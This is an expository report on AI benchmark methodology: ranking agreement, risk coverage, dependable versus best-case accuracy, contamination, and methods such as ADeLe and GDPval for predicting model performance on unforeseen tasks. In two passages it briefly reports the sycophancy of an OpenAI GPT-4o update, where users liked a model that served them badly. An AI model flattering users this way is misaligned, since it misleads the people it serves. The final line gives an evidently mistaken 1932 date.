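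### Why imperfect benchmarks can still rank models

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt's defence depends on distinguishing scores from rankings.

Hardt's evidence comes from image recognition, where the ImageNet benchmark guided research for most of the 2010s. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller benchmark, with tiny pictures in ten classes, yet popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could while matching its size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. But the accuracy figures did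 not carry over between datasets, even similar ones.

Differences in test preparation make language models harder to rank. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers use their knowledge of evaluation tasks during training. For instance, a developer who knows that benchmarks use multiple-choice questions might include many of them in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this cheating, but it distorts comparisons. Hardt likens the result to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one through better preparation.

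In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same preparation. They fine-tuned 61 open models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, then tested them on that benchmark's held-out questions. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks agree on 76% of pairs, and a τ of 0.76 means that they agree on 88%.

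Those were the averages before and after the extra training. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including the two mathematics benchmarks, where it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Before the training, agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks was lower than their agreement with the common-sense benchmarks (0.64), which fits what Desai and colleagues found about labels. A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before the training and 86% afterwards.

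This evidence gives a developer or deployer a useful starting point for tasks nobody has tested. If two models get the same preparation, the one that does better on one benchmark will probably do better on others. It is less clear how far this extends to today's leading models. All 61 models came out before 2025 and had at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smallest had 70 million, so many pairs were very unequal and easy to rank. Two leading models of similar strength are harder to rank. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice, so the agreement may not extend to tasks that involve long documents or many steps.

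The method also requires training questions, which many benchmarks no longer supply, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial providers do not readily give. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of training that needs no such questions, and reports similar gains in agreement between related benchmarks. Giving every model the same tuning before the test may also improve developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a competition with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If all models are tuned equally, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

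A combined leaderboard is still not trustworthy. Hardt warns that adding weak models to a leaderboard that covers many tasks can change the order at the top. Suppose that a leaderboard uses average rank, and model A beats model B on two tests out of three. A has ranks 1, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.33, while B has 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.67, so A leads. If two weaker models are added that come third and fourth on the first two tests but land between B and A on the last, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2.0. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

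### Why a high rank may not be good enough

A model's rank on a public benchmark does not show a deployer whether the model can do the job. Suppose three models score 95%, 90% and 85% on a public benchmark of contract questions, and 70%, 60% and 50% on one insurer's letters. The ranking is the same on both, but an insurer that needs 90% should not use any of the three. With the same benchmark scores, the models could instead have scored 99%, 98% and 97% on the letters, and the insurer could have chosen the cheapest.

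Equal preparation measures what a model could do after fine-tuning, but someone who asks a chat assistant to do something unexpected gets the model as it is. Zhang and colleagues recommend their method for choosing a model to adapt, and direct testing for judging whether a model is ready for deployment.

Users may not notice the differences that benchmarks measure. In late 2025, Awan and colleagues surveyed AI assistant users, recruited mainly through technology forums, and used 237 of the 388 responses to compare products. Satisfaction ratings for Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable, despite large differences in benchmark performance and funding. More than 80% of the active users who gave full answers used at least two assistants.

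The survey is weak evidence that the three products are equally good. It included only 59 users of Claude and 58 of DeepSeek, and Awan and colleagues set a very strict threshold for pairwise differences to allow for the number of comparisons, so they could easily have missed a moderate gap. The ratings also partly reflect habit. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come from a competitor. Respondents were judging whole products, including the price and the interface, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update had already shown that users can like a model that serves them badly. The survey does suggest that a model can lead on benchmarks without making users noticeably happier.

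### How well benchmarks cover known risks

A developer can at least check whether public benchmarks cover the problems that people have already named. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists characteristics that developers of the most powerful models should assess because these could contribute to large-scale harm. The list has 13 capabilities, such as using tools or assisting cyberattacks, and nine propensities (tendencies such as inventing facts or showing bias). *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared the list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ, BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam.

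Experts first labelled 597 of the questions by hand, marking every item on the list that each question tested. Prandi and colleagues then tried three language models on the same task and used the one that agreed most closely with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts beyond chance was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect.

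Most of the questions fell into a few categories, and one question could count in several. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to invent facts, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. Only 31 questions in the collection concerned offensive cyber skills, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

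The large numbers overstate what the benchmarks test. Most of the questions under invented facts are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, which got the label because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions into four broad risks and gave harmful manipulation 88.2% coverage, but nearly all of that comes from questions on facts and stereotypes. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

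The zeros apply to six benchmarks, and Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out tests of coding and mathematics. Coding tests are more relevant to cyberattacks and automated AI research than exam questions are, so the zeros probably overstate the gaps there. Specialised safety tests also exist. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and calls cybersecurity testing "quite mature". The question totals are also inflated. *Bench-2-CoP* counts 115,700 MMLU questions, while Hardt counts 14,042. The larger figure equals the size of the full MMLU download, most of which is training material. The study is best read as showing that the most familiar benchmarks provide little information about several risks that regulators have already identified.

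### Best performance and dependable performance

Even when a benchmark covers a task, the usual score doesn't show how consistently the model succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency with 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic and difficulty. The team kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original without tools. They then asked each of 18 recent models every question six times.

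Kelly and colleagues used the results to calculate how often a model is right on a single try. For each family of four questions, they also calculated the model's best performance, which is the chance that at least one of its 16 answers (four tries per question) is right, and its dependable performance, which is the chance that all 16 are right.

Suppose a model tries each of the four questions in a family six times, answering three correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times. Its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or about 96%. If four of the six tries at the fourth question are drawn at random, five of the 15 possible draws avoid the mistake, so the chance that all four answers are correct is one third. Because the model never misses the other three questions, its dependable score for the whole family is also one third, while its best score is 100%.

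These are the results for some of the models, averaged over all families:

| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
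| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Small differences between models also grew under the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every try had to be right, though a few of those points came from refusals to answer, which count as failures.

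Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who asks for ten slogans and picks one benefits from the model's best performance. A company that uses a model to read thousands of invoices without checking its work needs dependable performance. A developer that doesn't know which of these uses its model will get should report both.

On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in dependable performance came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A deployer that tests a task once will notice a consistent failure but may not notice an occasional one until after launch.

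Success on one task can also reveal little about a very similar one. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed just one question and solved the other three every time. A developer that tested one question at random from such a family would have had a three in four chance of missing the failure. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but there were few failures on the other three.

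The types of question that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, and the models showed the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. Longer reasoning helped much less on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its dependable score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. A developer may therefore be wrong to assume that its model can handle a new use because a child could, especially if the use involves pictures.

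Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so their set is much harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, and the 86% doesn't estimate how often models get everyday requests right. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they attempted them only once and weren't given the variants, so the results don't show that people are more dependable than models.

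### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. One example is the column for at least one correct answer in 16, which barely distinguishes the best model in the table from the worst. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives an older example, the MNIST test of recognising handwritten digits, on which current methods score about 99.87%. Developers can still use a saturated benchmark to check whether an update has broken something basic. But it can't show how well a model would handle harder tasks, and an unforeseen use may be harder than anything in the test.

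Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data. The model may then remember answers it could not have worked out, which doesn't help it with new tasks. A contaminated score therefore overstates performance on unforeseen uses by an unknown amount. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data. Outsiders can't measure this overlap directly because they can't see the training data.

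Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for indirect signs that models had memorised benchmark questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark and had one copy of a model pass each question to a second copy, which had to answer it. In the clean condition, the first copy passed on the question as completely as it could. In the noisy conditions, one or more copies deleted useful information, reworded the question and added irrelevant material. Across several models, accuracy was often higher in the noisy conditions, even though damaged questions should be harder to answer. The size of the increase varied from model to model. Song and colleagues think the fragments of the question that were passed on may together have triggered memories of the original.

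Other explanations are possible. The clean condition used one copy to pass on the question, while some noisy conditions used several, and several rewordings might make a question clearer or hint at the answer. With only 100 questions, a gap of a few points could also be due to chance. The results give reason to suspect that equal scores are not always equally trustworthy, but they don't show how much of any score comes from memory.

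Keeping questions secret is a partial remedy. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest, so developers cannot train on the full set. But the published questions show what the hidden ones are like, so a developer can train its model on thousands of similar puzzles. This would raise the model's score on the hidden questions without necessarily improving its performance on uses that look nothing like them.

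## Predicting results on new tasks from measured abilities

A developer that has no test for a use can still predict how well its model will do there if it can describe what the use requires and what the model can do. Benchmark labels are too vague for this. A more precise method is to rate each task by how much reasoning, knowledge and other abilities it requires, and to rate the model on the same scales from its test results. The developer can then compare an untested task with ones the model has already attempted, even in different fields. This method assumes that a model does about equally well on tasks with similar ratings, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that some such assumption is necessary.

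Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a detailed version of this method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They call it ADeLe, after the "annotated demand levels" they attach to test items. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe uses 18 rubrics, each a set of written instructions for rating one aspect of a task. Eleven describe mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and "mind modelling" (working out what other people believe or want). Five describe knowledge, from everyday facts to applied fields such as law and medicine. The other two cover atypicality and volume, which make a task harder without calling for more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that a similar task has appeared online or in textbooks, and volume grows with the time a competent person would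 need. Evaluators also record how hard the answer is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75 out of 100, because a random guess would be wrong 75% of the time.

With each rubric, a rater gives the task a demand level from 0 (no demand) to 5+, guided by three example tasks for every level. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues say they base the levels on how many people it would take to find one who succeeds. At level 2, a group of 100 people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who can do the task, which means about 3% of people can do it. At level 3, it takes a group of 1,000. The actual ratings seem looser. Both the human raters and the AI rater put a question about enlarging a 4-by-6 cm picture to a width of 10 cm at level 2 for mathematical knowledge, but far more than 3% of adults could work out the new length. The levels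 are therefore safer to read as a ranking of tasks than as estimates of how many people can do them.

GPT-4o assigned the 289,944 demand levels because rating thousands of items by hand would cost too much. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, in which raters revise their answers after seeing each other's. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. The five people averaged 0.83 with each other, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus.

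The choice of AI rater mattered little as long as the rater was a strong model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, the final predictions were almost as accurate. A much smaller Llama model agreed less with the people, and its ratings led to somewhat worse predictions.

### From test results to an ability profile

The developer next runs its model on the rated items and measures, for each scale, how the success rate falls as the demand rises. Most items make several demands at once, so a failure on a question at level 3 for law might be due to a level 5 demand for mathematics. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by counting an item at level 3 of a scale only if none of its other demands is above 3. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates on each scale, and the model's ability score is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. The 18 scores make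 up the model's ability profile.

For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get most level 3 questions right and fewer than half of those at level 5. Its accuracy on the same test was 62%, but that figure depends on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the test were filled with copies of its level 5 questions, accuracy would drop below 40%, while the ability score would stay at 4.3.

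Ability scores are less certain for strong models. The highest level in the data is 5, and some models still succeed on many items there, so the curve has to extend beyond the tested levels. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20 and give this assumption half the total weight when they fit the curve. A score of 6 or 7 therefore depends as much on the assumption as on the model's performance.

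The profiles show differences that an average would hide. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. OpenAI and DeepSeek models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, even when they were fairly small. A developer that replaces a large model with a small reasoning model should therefore expect more trouble in uses that need obscure facts than in uses that need logic, even if the two models have the same average score.

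### An invented task, worked through

Suppose a housing charity wants a model to read a long lease and tell a tenant whether the landlord can charge for roof repairs. The developer has never tested the model on this task. A rater applies the rubrics and finds three substantial demands: level 3 for attention (finding the right clauses), level 4 for applied knowledge (housing law) and level 3 for logical reasoning. The model's ability scores on those scales are 4, 3 and 5.

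The supplement to the *Nature* version gives a formula for turning such numbers into a prediction. On each scale, the chance of success is σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the chance is 50% when ability equals demand.

| Scale | Demand of the task | Ability of the model | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| Applied knowledge | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 5 | 88% |

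One way to combine the chances is the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. Here it is the cube root of 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.88, or about 56%. The ordinary average would be 63%. The geometric mean is lower because it gives more weight to the weakest scale, which makes sense if strong logic cannot make up for ignorance of the law. (The full formula uses all 18 scales and the chance of guessing correctly.)

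The calculation also suggests that the charity could improve its chances by pasting the relevant law into the prompt, which might lower the knowledge demand to level 2. The chance on that scale would then rise to 73%, and the combined figure to about 78%. The same kind of difference would appear with Reynolds's hypothetical legal model, which could answer questions about supplied text but might not find the authorities itself. Both tasks count as "legal reasoning", but they have different demand levels.

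The formula is only roughly accurate. When Zhou and colleagues tested the geometric-mean version on their 15 models, its predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 21 percentage points on average.

For serious predictions they use a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts items into groups of similar items using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the demand for applied knowledge is above 3. Its prediction for a new item is the share of that item's group that the model got right, and the forest averages the predictions of all its trees. If the model had answered 48% of items like the lease question correctly, the forest would predict about a 48% chance of a correct answer. The forest uses the demand levels and the model's past results, but not the ability profile, which serves to explain predictions to people.

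### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 16,108 text items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They first trained a random forest for each model on nine tenths of the items and used it to predict the model's results on the rest, so the forest had seen other items from the same tasks. They then made the test harder by withholding whole tasks from training, and then whole benchmarks.

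They report two measures, AUROC and calibration error. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a predictor separates successes from failures. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. Calibration error measures how closely the predicted chances match the model's actual success rates. If a predictor gives 100 items an 80% chance and the model gets 75 of them right, the gap is 5 points. The calibration error is the average of such gaps.

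A predictor can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that gives every item the model's average accuracy will be well calibrated on familiar tasks, but its AUROC will be 0.5 because every item gets the same score.

The table compares ADeLe with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One is a Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other is a random forest that uses a numerical summary of the words. All figures are averages weighted toward the more accurate models.

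| Withheld from training | AUROC, ADeLe | AUROC, fine-tuned Llama | AUROC, word summary | Calibration error, ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.1 points |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 2.2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 3.7 points |

On familiar tasks, predictions from demand levels had no higher AUROC than those from the fine-tuned model, but training took four seconds per model instead of 300 hours. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand levels had an advantage in AUROC, while the word summary did no better than chance. Words associated with failure on a chemistry benchmark may not help predict failure on a law exam, whereas a high demand for logic means something similar in both.

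The drop in AUROC differed greatly between models. GPT-4o's AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on withheld benchmarks, while that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The supplement to the *Nature* version gives almost the same overall averages (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747), though two of its captions appear to swap withheld tasks and withheld benchmarks. It also shows that o1's drop doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings, since o1's AUROC still fell from 0.84 to 0.67 with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater.

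Public summaries have described the results more favorably. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a post from one of the institutions behind the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That number closely matches the AUROC of predictions for those models on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the profile as a way to predict performance on "any tasks", which goes well beyond the 20 text benchmarks.

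A simpler predictor also did surprisingly well. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained a random forest on that rating alone. Its average AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks, far below ADeLe's, but still 0.70 on withheld benchmarks. For the two largest DeepSeek reasoning models in the comparison, it predicted results on withheld benchmarks slightly better than the full set of ADeLe scales did. ADeLe's detailed ratings still help explain why a model is likely to fail, but a developer that only wants to know which new tasks are risky might get most of the benefit by asking a capable model to rate their difficulty.

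### Why unfamiliar benchmarks and strong models are harder to predict

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to gaps in the training data. With 18 scales and six levels each, there are about 100 trillion combinations of demands, and 20 benchmarks cover only a few regions of that space. If only one benchmark has items that demand a lot of chemistry knowledge, withholding it from training leaves the forest with no similar items to learn from. Zhou and colleagues expect that choosing items to cover the space better would make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but they have not tested this.

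Strong models also give the forest relatively few mistakes to learn from; o1 answered 84% of the items correctly. The scale stops at 5+, so a hard professional exam and an unsolved research problem can get the same rating. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items at the top of the current one.

More data would not remove all the prediction errors. Some items have wrong answer keys, and a model can get an item right by guessing or from memory. Two phrasings of the same question would normally have the same demand levels, so the forest would give them the same chance of success even if the model answers only one correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* found such failures to be common. ADeLe could at most predict how often they occur, but not which questions would cause them.

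For o1 on withheld benchmarks, the calibration error was only 1.5 points, despite the weak AUROC. The predictions may therefore be useful to a developer that needs an approximate success rate for a new field, but they are much less suitable for deciding which individual requests a person should check.

### Using demand levels to find gaps in benchmarks

The ratings can also show what a set of benchmarks leaves untested. Zhou and colleagues drew up a demand profile for each of their 20 benchmarks, showing how many items fall at each level of each scale. A civil service exam presented as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time consisted almost entirely of easy items, so they could not show where a good model starts to fail.

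Such profiles can settle some disputes about what models can do. Zhou and colleagues discuss OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems on which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could cite these scores as proof that AI can reason or that it can't. The profiles show that the easy problems mostly demand reasoning at about level 3 and the hard ones at level 4, which is close to the limit of the model's ability. In RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, scores dropped when models had to write proofs instead of giving a number. The RIMO paper attributed the drop to mathematical reasoning, but the proofs also demanded more comprehension and especially more skill in written expression, and they were graded differently.

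For unforeseen uses, the most informative parts of the profile are those with the fewest test items. Across the ADeLe collection, few items placed high demands on verbal expression, spatial reasoning or mind modelling, and only around 300 items supported the results for mind modelling. Drafting a difficult letter or advising someone about a relationship depends heavily on expression and on understanding people. A developer could see from the profile that its tests provide little evidence about such work, even without having foreseen these particular uses.

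ADeLe would still not have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because it measures whether a model can get an answer right, and sycophancy is a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could write rubrics for tendencies and values, but the current 18 rubrics do not cover them.

### Item response theory and missing scores

ADeLe borrows much of its reasoning from item response theory, a set of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability a, each question has a difficulty d, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(a − d), where σ is the logistic function. Someone with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 3. More complex versions add a number for how sharply a question separates strong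 from weak test-takers, and another for guessing. A computer estimates all these numbers together from a table of which test-takers answered which questions correctly.

Evaluators can use the results to shorten a benchmark by giving a new model only the most informative questions and estimating its score on the rest. But Zhou and colleagues stress that the standard method cannot predict the result on a question no test-taker has tried, because the question's difficulty is unknown. The estimates also depend on who took the test. This matters more for AI models, which change quickly, than for exams, where one year's students resemble the next year's. One study of language models found three underlying factors in their scores, and another, a few months later, found only one.

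In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) predict whether a model will answer a question correctly without needing earlier answers to that question. They listed 35 abilities used in mathematics questions, such as particular algebra topics or multi-step problem solving. A language model marked which abilities each question uses, and experts checked samples of its work. The researchers then estimated every model's level on each ability from its answers to other questions. For a new question, they need only the list of abilities it uses, and they set its difficulty to the middle of the scale. They subtract that difficulty from the model's level on each listed ability and pass the results to a small neural network, built so that a higher ability can never lower the predicted chance of a correct answer.

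The average AUROC across 41 models and three mathematics benchmarks was above 0.81 for new questions from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 for questions from a different one. Separate versions for physics, chemistry and computer science reached 0.77 to 0.79. Standard item response theory necessarily scored 0.5 because it had to treat all new questions as equally difficult.

These figures look better than ADeLe's 0.75 on withheld benchmarks, but the tests were easier. Zhang and colleagues moved from one mathematics benchmark to another, whereas a benchmark withheld from ADeLe could cover a new subject. Each subject also needed its own list of abilities, with 58 for chemistry and 12 for computer science. A developer could use this method to predict results on new questions in a field it has already mapped, but would have to map an unexpected field first.

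Score completion estimates scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The evaluator makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then estimates the empty cells from the full ones. Suppose two older models scored 80 and 60 on a law exam, and 70 and 50 on a test about contracts. If a new model scores 75 on the exam, a reasonable estimate for the contracts test is 65. Real tables are larger and less regular, but the method can work because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, as they did in the train-before-test experiment.

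Score completion cannot fill an entirely empty column. At least a few models must already have been run on the new benchmark, and those models need scores on other benchmarks too. According to Zhou and colleagues, "observational scaling laws", which connect benchmark scores with the computing power used in training, have a similar limit. They can predict how a new model from a known family will score, but only on a benchmark already in the data. Score completion therefore suits a developer that wants to skip an expensive run of an existing test. For a task that has just appeared, the developer would have to wait for other people's results.

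### Predicting from a description alone

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tried to predict scores from even less information. They assembled EVALCAST, a collection of 2,290 records from published papers. Each record pairs a score with a written description of the task, the data and the scoring method. The description leaves out the dataset's name and any results. All the scores are for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. A second language model reads the description and predicts the score.

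The best predictor was GPT-5, whose predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points for results from 2025. Always guessing the average score gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. The descriptions clearly helped GPT-5 predict scores, but errors this large make it hard to tell a usable product from an unusable one. A model predicted to score 75 on a task could easily score 60 or 90.

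GPT-5 was better at ranking tasks by difficulty. Park and colleagues compared pairs of results that came from the same paper, dataset and set-up and differed only in which part of the dataset the model had to answer. GPT-5 picked the harder part well over half the time, and more often when the gap between the two results was large. Such rankings can help a developer decide which of several possible tests to build first. But these pairs were easier to rank than a tax question and a children's story would be, because the two tasks in each pair were otherwise nearly the same.

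Seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from guessing the average, and GPT-5 did better on the same items. These 140 predictions are weak evidence about people in general, but they suggest that expert intuition is not a reliable substitute for testing.

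GPT-5 had no search tool in the main experiments, but it could have seen the results during training. In a separate experiment with search, Park and colleagues found that ordinary web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they switched to a restricted search tool. With that tool, GPT-5's error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points. They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. The average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, close to the earlier figures. GPT-5's confidence was also somewhat informative, since its 23 most confident predictions were off by only 9.3 points.

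Using these descriptions may overstate what a developer could do, because Park and colleagues took them from finished papers, whose writers had already chosen the data, format and scoring rule. A developer that hears of a new use from a customer may know only, for example, that people want help with visa applications. Published benchmarks are also not a random sample of tasks, because researchers tend to publish those that are interesting or that models do badly on.

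The methods differ most in what the developer has to know about the new task:

| Method | Information about the new task | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | The text of each item | Success on each item |
| Standard item response theory | Other test-takers' answers to the same items | Success on each item |
| *Beyond Scores* | The abilities each question uses | Success on each question |
| Score completion | Other models' scores on the same benchmark | Overall score |
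| EVALCAST | A written description | Overall score |

None of these methods can predict performance on a use that nobody has thought of, because each needs at least a description of the use. They can shorten the time between someone noticing a use and having a first estimate. A developer could also publish its model's ability profile, so that a deployer with an unusual task could rate the task's demands and see where the model is likely to struggle before collecting any data.

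### Long agent tasks and current models

The evidence for all these methods comes mostly from single questions with short, checkable answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve agent-like work, in which a model takes many steps and adapts to what it finds. The mathematics and science tests in *Beyond Scores* involve no such work.

Long tasks are difficult for ADeLe in particular because an item's length affects its difficulty separately from its other demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. It requires the same level of quantitative reasoning as one addition, but the model has ten chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step of a job right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete 50 steps without an error only about 8% of the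 time. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so their success rate could be much higher. The volume scale reflects a job's length, but none of the 18 scales directly measures how well a model recovers from mistakes. Raters also can't fully assess a task in advance if its later steps depend on what the agent discovers.

Language models that predict scores from descriptions also have trouble with this. Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. Of these, 32% came from underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps, and 22% came from assuming that a model's general ability would carry over equally well to every task.

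The models in these studies are also old by the standards of late 2026. ADeLe's published prediction results stop at o1, and EVALCAST predicts only the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft says that GPT-5 shows gains in reasoning on ADeLe's scales, but gives no figures for how well the method predicts GPT-5's results. The drop for o1 suggests that its successors will be harder to predict, since they would fail even fewer of the existing items.

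Repeating the study on a current model would not be especially expensive, because Zhou and colleagues offer a reduced set of 6,179 items that gives nearly the same profiles as the full one. Finding items above level 5 and long tasks that can be graded reliably is harder. Until a developer has those, it will have to test agent uses by running the agent on them.

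## Tests drawn from real work and real conversations

A developer that wants to test its model on whole jobs must first choose the jobs. If its own staff think them up, the test will contain only uses they have foreseen. They can instead start from a list of what other people do and pick tasks from it by a fixed rule. The sample can then include jobs that nobody on the staff would have thought of, though it will still miss whatever the list omits. Developers have drawn tasks from catalogues of paid work and from records of what people have already asked models to do.

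### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues used US economic statistics to choose the occupations in OpenAI's *GDPval*. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, about five per sector, which gave them 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. They had GPT-4o label each task that the O*NET catalogue lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital.

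People from those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert an average of about seven hours each. Every task went through at least three human reviews.

For a smaller set of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. The experts agreed with each other in 71% of cases. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's work sometimes included its name.

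A developer that reports only the win rate against professionals leaves out how serious the model's losses were. When further experts examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that included insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

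Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in June, 1932, which is on a different scale from the experts' percentages.

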